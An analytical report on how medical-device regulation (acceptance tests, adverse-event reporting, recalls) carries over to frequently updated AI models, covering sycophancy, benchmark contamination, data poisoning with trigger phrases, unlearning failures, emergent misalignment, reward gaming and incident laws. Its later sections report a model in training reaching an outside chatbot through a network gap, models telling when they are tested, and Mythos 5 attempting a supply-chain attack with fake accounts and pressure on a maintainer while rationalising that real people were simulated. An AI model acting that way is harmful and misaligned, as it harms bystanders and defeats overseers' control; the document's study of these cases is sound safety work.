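A larger A/B test would not have prevented this, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the update. The review needed a separate measure of sycophancy, such as how often the model endorses a plan that it would criticize if the user did not seem attached to it.

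The FDA's rule on assessing changes together would have helped only if OpenAI had also had a test for sycophancy. OpenAI did test the combined model, but without a sycophancy test it could not see how the changes together affected that behavior.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

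A developer can fix the release criteria beforehand and still let experts block a release, if the protocol gives the experts a veto but no power to approve an update that failed. They could then stop an update even if it had met every pass mark.

Cursor acknowledged a similar gap in its measurements when it introduced Composer 2.5. It said existing benchmarks poorly captured the model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task, although both matter to users.

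A medical program can also get worse in a way that its main score doesn't measure. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a program that predicts patients' risk over 12 months while the condition gradually becomes more or less common. The program's AUC, a standard score for how well it ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones, stays at about 0.83. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and true risks, rises from 0.02 to 0.12. AUC can stay steady while calibration worsens because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a program doubled every patient's predicted risk, the order would not change, but doctors might treat many people unnecessarily.

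Chakraborty also tracks the average harm among the worst 5% of prediction failures, which more than triples, from 0.08 to 0.28. He made up the numbers for illustration, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. The example still shows why a protocol needs more than one measure, including at least one that covers the worst cases instead of the average.

### Reusing the same test

Even a well-chosen test becomes less informative as a developer reuses it, most obviously because its questions get into the training data. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that public coding benchmarks often use old open-source projects, which models may have seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the correct fixes from memory.

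Cursor uses CursorBench, a private test built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks are closer to ordinary work than those in the public tests. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. Cursor regularly replaces the tasks as its product and users' habits change.

However, a developer can't compare scores from different editions of a test. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench in its technical report, but 52.2% on a later edition with harder tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the harder edition. Someone who compared the two models' launch scores would see a gain of about two points, when the gain on the same tasks was 11. A developer that changes its test therefore has to rerun its saved copy of the original model on the new edition.

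#### What reuse does to an acceptance test

Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because the developer learns something from each result. Suppose it makes 20 candidates, each exactly at the margin, and gives each an independent test. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the developer then releases the candidate that passed, it has chosen an update that passed mainly by chance. Counting attempts is therefore as important as setting the pass mark. This is a good reason for the FDA's limits on repeating a failed test.

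Reusing the same requests also makes mistakes last longer. If the developer draws new requests for every update, the next update's test will probably catch a version that wrongly passed, provided the loss persists and the developer still compares with the original. At Cursor's pace, that would be five hours later. If the developer reuses the same requests, a weakness they do not cover can survive every test, so a thousand passes on one set are much weaker evidence than a thousand passes on new sets.

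#### Fresh tests and slower releases

The safest remedy is to test every update on a fresh, sealed set of requests. With the paired test described above, 1,752 updates would need about 55 million new dangerous requests a year. Software could generate them, but many would probably be variations on a few themes, whereas the calculation assumes that the sample represents what people might ask.

A cheaper option is to test only a limited number of updates on each set. The developer might use a set 20 times, then retire it and give it to the training team to study the failures in detail. Until then, the testers would tell the training team only whether each version had passed. The team could learn very little about 31,000 requests from 20 pass-or-fail results, but if it saw which requests each version failed, it would soon know what to fix to pass the test.

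The developer could also release safety-relevant changes more slowly. In a narrow device, those changes are often easy to identify. In a general model, an update meant only to improve coding may also affect refusals, especially if training adjusts all the weights, as it did at Cursor. The experiment by Betley and colleagues showed how far such effects can spread. The developer should therefore assume that any change to the weights is relevant to safety until a test shows otherwise.

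As a workable compromise, the developer could keep training every five hours but release only one version a week to the public, after a full safety test. Testing would then require about 1.6 million fresh requests a year instead of 55 million. However, users' feedback would come from a version up to a week old, which makes this kind of training harder. Volunteers could try newer checkpoints in the meantime, but they can misuse a model as easily as anyone else, so these checkpoints would still need a safety test, though a shorter one.

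### What carries over unchanged

A developer of general AI can use several parts of the device test unchanged. It can keep test data out of training, set its criteria beforehand, compare each version with both the original and the previous one, and withhold any version that fails. These steps do not require knowing everything the model is for, but they do assume that it behaves the same way in a test as in use. That is doubtful for some models. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment.

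The FDA also asks whether the maker will count every patient in the study or leave out those whose cases did not follow the protocol. The same question applies to AI because a model can learn to produce the kind of result its developer discards, as Cursor's Composer did with broken tool calls. In an acceptance test, the developer should keep every request on which the model crashes, runs out of time or gives an unreadable answer, and decide beforehand how to score it.

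The reference standard is sometimes wrong, so the FDA asks whether its errors are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur in the same cases. A refusal test needs a grader to decide whether each answer was a refusal. One person spending a minute on each of 155,000 answers would need about 2,600 hours, so the developer will probably use another AI model as the grader. If the grader is closely related to the model under test, both may fail to recognize the same disguised request for a weapon, and the dangerous answer will count as safe.

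The developer can check the grader by having people reread a random sample of the answers it marked as refusals. If they reread 3,000 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the grader was wrong on fewer than 0.1% of such answers. At a minute each, the rereading would take 50 hours, which is practical for a weekly release but not for one every five hours.

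## Monitoring and recall when one update reaches everyone

Some faults are too rare for a release test to find. A developer that sends a new version 31,000 test requests without seeing a particular fault can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one request in 10,000. Device regulators rely on oversight after sale to find faults that tests miss. General AI needs the same oversight, but its scale changes how quickly faults are found and how many people they affect.

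### How the FDA watches devices in use

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, even if it harmed nobody the first time. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if the problem needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily, but few do, according to *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center guide (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025).

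The FDA can order the makers of some riskier devices to run a formal surveillance study, for example if a device's failure would have serious consequences or if the device stays in the body for more than a year. Sandalow and colleagues note that ongoing monitoring requirements are less common for devices that took the 510(k) route, as nearly all AI devices have.

If a device turns out to be unsafe, the maker usually recalls it voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall. In a recall, the hospital may send the product back, or the product may be corrected on site, for example with new instructions or a software update. For software, the quickest correction may be a rollback.

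### What adverse-event reports miss

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well this reporting works for AI. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose meter that works with a smartphone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that either product is unusually bad. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

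*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023. Some of the others may be very safe, but hospitals may also have failed to notice or report their faults.

The reports that exist often lack basic details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. In 73% of cases, the report didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Location matters particularly for AI because its performance can depend on a hospital's patients and equipment. The Scottish mammography program, for example, began recalling far more women after an upgrade to the X-ray machines. An investigator would struggle to find such a pattern in a database with no locations.

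The labels can also mislead. Babic and colleagues found two reports classified as deaths, but neither gave any reason to blame the device. Another report, classified as an injury, described a heart analysis that wrongly gave a patient a negative result, an error the company later attributed to a human analyst. Conversely, a remote monitoring platform had only two reports, both classified as malfunctions, but each described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

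The most basic problem is that each report describes a single event, which better form-filling would not change. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, because even if the 80% were accurate, one patient in five would not have the disease. A gradual loss of accuracy is equally hard to see in a single case, and it isn't a reportable event. Doctors who start ignoring a program because they find it useless also have no event to report.

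Rost rates the FDA's accountability as "strong" partly because of this database and the agency's power to order recalls. Given what Babic and colleagues found, that rating looks generous for AI devices. They suggest that makers also report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. That would tell the FDA more about gradual change, but a device that retrained itself daily could go through about 90 versions between reports.

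### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

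A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a slightly lower rate, with 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) recalled by August 2024 and a median of 458 days between authorization and recall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* reports a share of 5.8%, lower than for non-AI devices that went through the 510(k) route. Recalls of AI devices are uncommon, but many happen early, when a device is first used on ordinary patients.

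Ren and colleagues also checked whether each device appeared in MAUDE or in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Other evidence must have prompted those recalls, perhaps the maker's own testing or complaints that never reached a public database. Devices that appeared in at least one source were about ten times as likely to be recalled (27% against 2.7%). Appearing in these sources may therefore help predict a recall, although some European notices may only announce the same recall and so give no advance warning.

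The most common problems among recalled devices were with how they were used, including failures to use the software as its manufacturer expected. Ren and colleagues estimate that such problems roughly tripled the risk of recall at any given time, though the plausible range runs from no increase to a more than tenfold increase. This category would be hard to apply to general AI, because its developer has not said in detail how people should use it.

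Recall figures also leave out many repairs. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers had not labeled as recalls, and AI developers fix most faults through such updates. Updates can also cause faults. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* concludes that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices.

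### Measuring performance in use

The FDA has recognized that event reports are not enough. In draft guidance from January 2025, it said that makers of AI devices "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (*From Bench to Bedside*). That September, it asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in ordinary use. Its questions covered performance measures, data sources, the findings that should trigger a response, and how people and AI work together (*FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, In Compliance Magazine). Comments closed on December 1, 2025.

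The request created no new duties, and the FDA does not appear to have issued final guidance based on the replies. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the agency again mostly asked questions about monitoring. After years of work on adaptive devices, it has a much clearer procedure for approving changes than for checking how they turn out.

The difficulty is partly practical. To check a cancer prediction, the maker has to find out later from the hospital's records whether the patient had cancer. Sandalow and colleagues point out that many rural and poorer hospitals lack the resources for such monitoring. The FDA's advisers discussed a central registry for generative devices, but thought it would be difficult to set up across all health systems. The agency had almost 15% fewer staff in September 2025 than in 2023.

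A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count every conversation, record which version answered and, subject to privacy rules, search for signs of trouble. But it usually doesn't learn what happens after a conversation, such as whether bad advice about a medicine harmed the user who followed it.

### One fault at two scales

Suppose a mammogram program and a chatbot each have a fault that occurs once in a million uses. A hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year would see it about once in 20 years. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day.

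Neither developer could easily find this fault before release. To rule it out with 95% confidence, the developer needs n clean tests, where

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 3 million. The tests also have to resemble real use, and someone has to score all of them correctly. The chatbot handles three million real conversations in a little over four minutes. For a fault this rare, ordinary use therefore provides evidence much faster than testing, provided that someone recognizes the fault.

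A simple formula shows what scale does to the harm. Suppose the developer recognizes the fault after k complaints, and a share r of the people affected complain. Write U for the number of uses per day, p for the chance of the fault in each use, and T for the number of days between recognizing the fault and fixing it. The number of people affected is then about

k/r + UpT.

If the developer needs ten complaints and 1% of affected people complain, the first term is 1,000 people, however popular the product is. The chatbot affects that many in a day. A thousand hospitals using the mammogram program would have 50 faults a year in total, so reaching 1,000 would take 20 years. Scale increases the harm through the second term. Each day's delay in fixing the chatbot affects another 1,000 people, whereas a week's delay in fixing the mammogram program affects about one.

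The formula overstates how useful complaints are, because ten a day about one fault are easy to miss among many thousands about other things. For example, Anthropic did not immediately connect users' complaints with its serving faults in 2025. For some faults, such as insecure code or flattery, r is close to zero. Having more users speeds up the discovery of faults they notice, but a fault they don't notice can reach millions of people without producing a useful complaint.

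A fault in a shared model also affects every site at once. Human experts make many mistakes, but they rarely all start making the same one at the same time. If one clinic's mammogram program starts calling back three times as many women for further tests, the clinic may be able to send some of them elsewhere. If every clinic in the country had installed the same update overnight, none would have room for the extra patients.

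#### Releasing to a few people first

In the example, releasing each update to a small group first would reduce harm only after the developer had collected its ten complaints. If only 1% of conversations used the new version, collecting them would take 100 days, and by then the fault would still have affected 1,000 people. After that, each day's delay in responding would affect ten people instead of 1,000.

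A small release works much better if the developer watches the first users closely. If monitoring caught half of all faults instead of 1%, the developer would have its ten cases after about 20 people had been affected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company found new kinds of failure, which its earlier tests had not captured, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

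Close monitoring takes a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the computing power needed to monitor its internal research runs at roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. A company might accept that overhead for research but hesitate to extend it to every public conversation.

Small releases also need more time than rapid updates allow. If a new version came out every five hours, a 1% release would cover only about two million conversations before the next one, and the one-in-a-million fault would occur about twice.

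### Separate versions for each customer

If each customer's model learned separately, the developer would lose much of the benefit of scale in detecting faults. Suppose 10,000 customers share the billion daily conversations equally, so each version handles 100,000 a day. If only one version has the fault, it occurs about once every ten days. If 1% of affected people complain, the developer would receive about one complaint every three years. Despite the product's size, this fault would come to light about as slowly as one in a hospital device.

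A benefit of separate versions is that a fault in one harms only that customer's users. The developer could also compare versions and investigate any that behaved unlike the rest. However, each customer's model is meant to change as it learns, so the developer would have to distinguish a bad lesson from, for example, a law firm's ordinary habits. Without a record of what each version had learned, a complaint would be of little use, like a MAUDE report that omits the location.

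#### Harmful lessons on purpose

If a model learns from its users, attackers can damage it by feeding it harmful text, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

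In these experiments, even a huge volume of honest data did not cancel the effect of a few bad examples. The attack is also hard to detect because the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger phrase. The results have clear limits, though. Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the main experiments concerned a model's original training, not learning from users.

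In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied an attack closer to continual learning. The attacker asks a model to choose at random between a false answer and a harmless one, then gives the false answer a thumbs-up whenever it appears. Training the model on this feedback made it more likely to give the false answer to people who had not asked for it. The researchers used the method to teach a model invented facts and insecure coding habits.

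A developer can make these attacks harder by limiting how much the model learns from any one account and by holding new data back for checks before training. Both measures are easier with scheduled retraining than with a model that learns during conversations. An attacker with many accounts could still get around the limit, and holding data back helps only if the checks can recognize the poisoned examples.

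### Stopping a model and going back

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams drew on cybersecurity incident planning to propose a system for responding to dangerous faults in AI models. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a capability, forbid some uses or shut the model down. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access and get their business customers to agree to these steps in advance. Otherwise, a company might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model because so many other products depend on it.

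OpenAI has since built part of such a system. In November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to public release, including a central system for tracking research jobs. *Control Room* explains that the tracking system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system goes down. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each program.

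The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act, and that decision can take much longer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a September 20 incident in which a model in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job for two and a half hours.

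A chatbot with a billion daily conversations would handle about 400,000 in 35 seconds and more than 100 million in two and a half hours. The one-in-a-million fault would probably not occur in the first period, but would occur about 100 times in the second. A faster switch would help, but a developer could save more time by deciding beforehand what evidence justifies using it.

The 35-second limit also applies to research jobs, not to ChatGPT. Once a model is released, OpenAI relies partly on retrospective investigations, in which AI agents and staff look for misuse across several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞. Rolling back a public update can also take longer. OpenAI took about a day to reverse the GPT-4o update.

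#### What a rollback leaves behind

Even an immediate rollback only changes future answers. It doesn't recall emails the model has already sent or repair insecure code customers have already installed. The developer still has to find the people affected and tell them, much as a device maker has to contact hospitals.

Rollback is also harder when a model keeps learning. If the model learned something bad three weeks ago, the developer has to restore a version from before then and lose three weeks of good learning. It can retrain on the good data, but only if it kept the data and can tell which examples to leave out. If each customer has a separate model, the developer needs old copies of every one. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so full copies for 10,000 customers would need about 20,000 terabytes for each saved date. The developer could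 save much of this space by keeping each customer's learning in a small add-on to a shared model.

The developer of an open model may not know who has downloaded its weights. It can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. A device maker can contact the hospitals that bought its product, and even then many recalls stay open for years. O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude openly released models from their proposal because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. Any safety test for such a model has to come before release, because nobody can count on a recall afterwards.

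### Removing a single lesson

Ideally, a developer could remove the bad lesson from the current weights and keep everything else, which researchers call unlearning. After unlearning, a model often stops giving the unwanted answers, but the information may still be in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by applying existing unlearning methods to a set of facts, retraining the model on some of those facts and then asking it about the others. If the methods had removed the facts, relearning some should not have helped with the rest, but the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on them.

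A much more ordinary step, storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision, can have a similar effect. Developers often do this to make a model cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did it to models after unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits per weight. A developer could therefore test the full-precision model, find the unwanted knowledge mostly gone, and then restore much of it by releasing a lower-precision version.

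Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning holds up better for information that a model picked up in a later round of training than for facts from its original training. A lesson learned from users last week might therefore be easier to remove. But the Qwen3 experiments from July 2026 found traces of recently written facts even after the model had stopped producing them. For now, a developer that needs to be sure a lesson is gone should return to a copy from before the model learned it.

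### Who has to report an incident

Laws for frontier AI now include a version of the device reporting system. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues sets specific reporting deadlines for the companies that have signed it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

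| | US medical devices | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Signatories with models that have systemic risk | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches; major disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model |
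| How soon | Manufacturers: 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases | Two days for infrastructure, five for cybersecurity, ten for a death, 15 for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The reporting deadlines for frontier AI are mostly shorter than the usual 30 days for devices. The EU code also asks for updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. But the AI rules in the table place the reporting duty on developers, whereas a hospital must report a death even if the device's manufacturer has not noticed it. California lets members of the public report incidents, but doesn't require businesses that use a model to report them.

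California's threshold is also much higher. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maker of a mammogram program has to file a report if the program contributes to one patient's serious injury, but a chatbot's developer probably doesn't have to tell California if its bad medical advice injures one person. A widely used model could do a lot of harm through many separate injuries, and the law leaves it unclear whether hundreds of them from the same faulty update would count as a single incident. The EU code is broader, since even one death can count if the model contributed to it indirectly.

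The rules also differ on near misses. Device makers must report a dangerous malfunction even if no one was hurt. In California, most categories of reportable incident require actual harm, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A tendency to flatter users, or a slow decline in the quality of medical advice, would not clearly qualify under either set of AI rules until it led to serious harm.

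Companies can disclose more than the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and the company says it investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm. This approach covers near misses better than California's law does, but OpenAI decides what to publish.

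AI developers could also avoid two of MAUDE's main weaknesses fairly easily. They already know how many conversations each hosted version handles, so they could report a failure rate as well as an incident count. They could name the exact version involved, as long as they labeled it before it changed again.

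## Goals that testing cannot confirm

Testing a medical device assumes that testers can score its output against a reference standard and that it performs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Both assumptions hold for a program that reads mammograms. A biopsy shows whether the program was right about a tumor, and the program processes an archived image from a study the same way it processes a new one from a clinic. Neither assumption holds for the goals a general model is disposed to pursue, although its safety may depend more on those goals than on any single answer.

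Testers can sample a behavior, such as whether an assistant asks before it deletes a file. A goal here means a lasting tendency to steer towards some outcome across many situations, and a model can have one whether or not it has feelings or wishes. Testers have to infer goals from behavior, and they have no equivalent of a biopsy to check the inference against.

Suppose an office assistant asks for permission before deleting files in all of 1,000 simulated tasks. It may have a general tendency to protect users' files (disposition A), or a tendency to ask only where its training would have penalized it for not asking (disposition B). By Bayes' rule,

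odds of A over B after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | A) / P(pass | B).

If a system with either disposition would pass every time, the last fraction is 1 and the test does not change the odds. Another 100,000 tasks of the same kind would not change them either. To tell A from B, the testers have to devise a convincing situation in which the two dispositions lead to different conduct, such as a task where nobody seems likely to check.

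A mammogram program can also be right for the wrong reason, such as having learned to recognize the scanner used for the sickest patients. A test at a hospital with different scanners will usually expose this, because the program does not change its behavior when tested.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code spoiled its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended.

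The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. The copies became broadly misaligned. One, trained on bad advice about cars, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for a developer to filter out of training data. Reinforcement learning, the method behind Cursor's updates, had the same effect when the reward favored wrong answers.

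Training on just 120 examples of secure code also reversed the misalignment, reducing the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. When good and bad examples were mixed, misalignment appeared only if at least a quarter of the health advice examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were bad.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into components called features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the retrained copies. On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original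 training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on it strengthens the model's imitation of that character, including the character's other behavior.

Later work broadly supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds experiments that intervene directly on a model's internals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the training helps predict how it will answer afterwards. Such predictions could help developers choose which questions to test.

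#### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Diluting or correcting bad training data can hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as would usually happen in a product's training data. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to answer in a format that resembled the code, the model gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and still did so 22.3% of the time when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

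Contexts unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Corrective training had a similar weakness. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions. But with the code format, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which is low, though about ten times the rate without that format.

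Dubiński and colleagues also qualify a reassuring result from the original experiment, in which models had seemed unaffected if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing material for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

An acceptance test could easily miss a change like this. Suppose ten of the test's 10,000 requests resemble the bad training data, and the updated model misbehaves on 22.3% of such requests. That would produce about two failures on average, or 0.02% of the test, well inside a margin of 0.1 percentage points. A customer whose requests all resembled the bad data would see the failure in more than one request in five.

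The researchers made these datasets bad on purpose, and they describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. The results give much stronger support to the claim that a standard test can miss such a change than to the claim that a weekly update would usually cause one.

### Safety lost through ordinary learning

Data from real users will mostly be better than this, and the evidence suggests that ordinary data has milder effects. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on harmless human-written text made it slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after five to ten steps. Broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become somewhat incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. A developer would probably notice the incoherence.

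Reward gaming is a more realistic danger, because it happened to Cursor's Composer in normal production training. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed increases in deception, invented facts and sabotage of oversight. The model would have passed under a change plan that listed only the main test.

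Some of the damage is visible inside the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) covers several models that gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on bad examples. In all of them, features linked to refusal and helping people in a crisis weakened, while features linked to manipulation and requests to bypass restrictions strengthened.

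An agent can become less safe even if its weights don't change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, accumulating memories, building tools or revising their own workflows. It found that even in agents built on leading models of the time, safety could decline as memories built up, and that the agents sometimes introduced vulnerabilities in the tools they made and reused. A developer that froze the weights and retested only the model would miss both problems.

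### The UK incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a serious incident during a routine cybersecurity test. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test on July 28, 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

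*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted the code to a real project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

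In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

#### What the replays changed

During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited its summary. They first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

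The researchers ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Software without internet access simulated the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such an order in the task instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

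Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

Mythos 5 also gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, including 15 kinds of argument that Järviniemi and colleagues considered clearly invalid. Most commonly, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, even though it had been in use since June of that year. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on with its task.

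#### What remains uncertain about its aims

The replays show what Mythos 5 does in this situation much better than they show why. Järviniemi and colleagues see signs of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusion depends on what would let it finish the task. They think the underlying tendency is probably to complete assigned tasks, but say this is hard to analyze. They also suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

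They had no detailed information about the training, so their evidence for these explanations is indirect. Much of it is the model's own answers and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and neither necessarily reflects what determines its actions. All the experiments were cybersecurity exercises, so they don't show how Mythos 5 would treat a stranger's interests in other tasks, such as booking travel.

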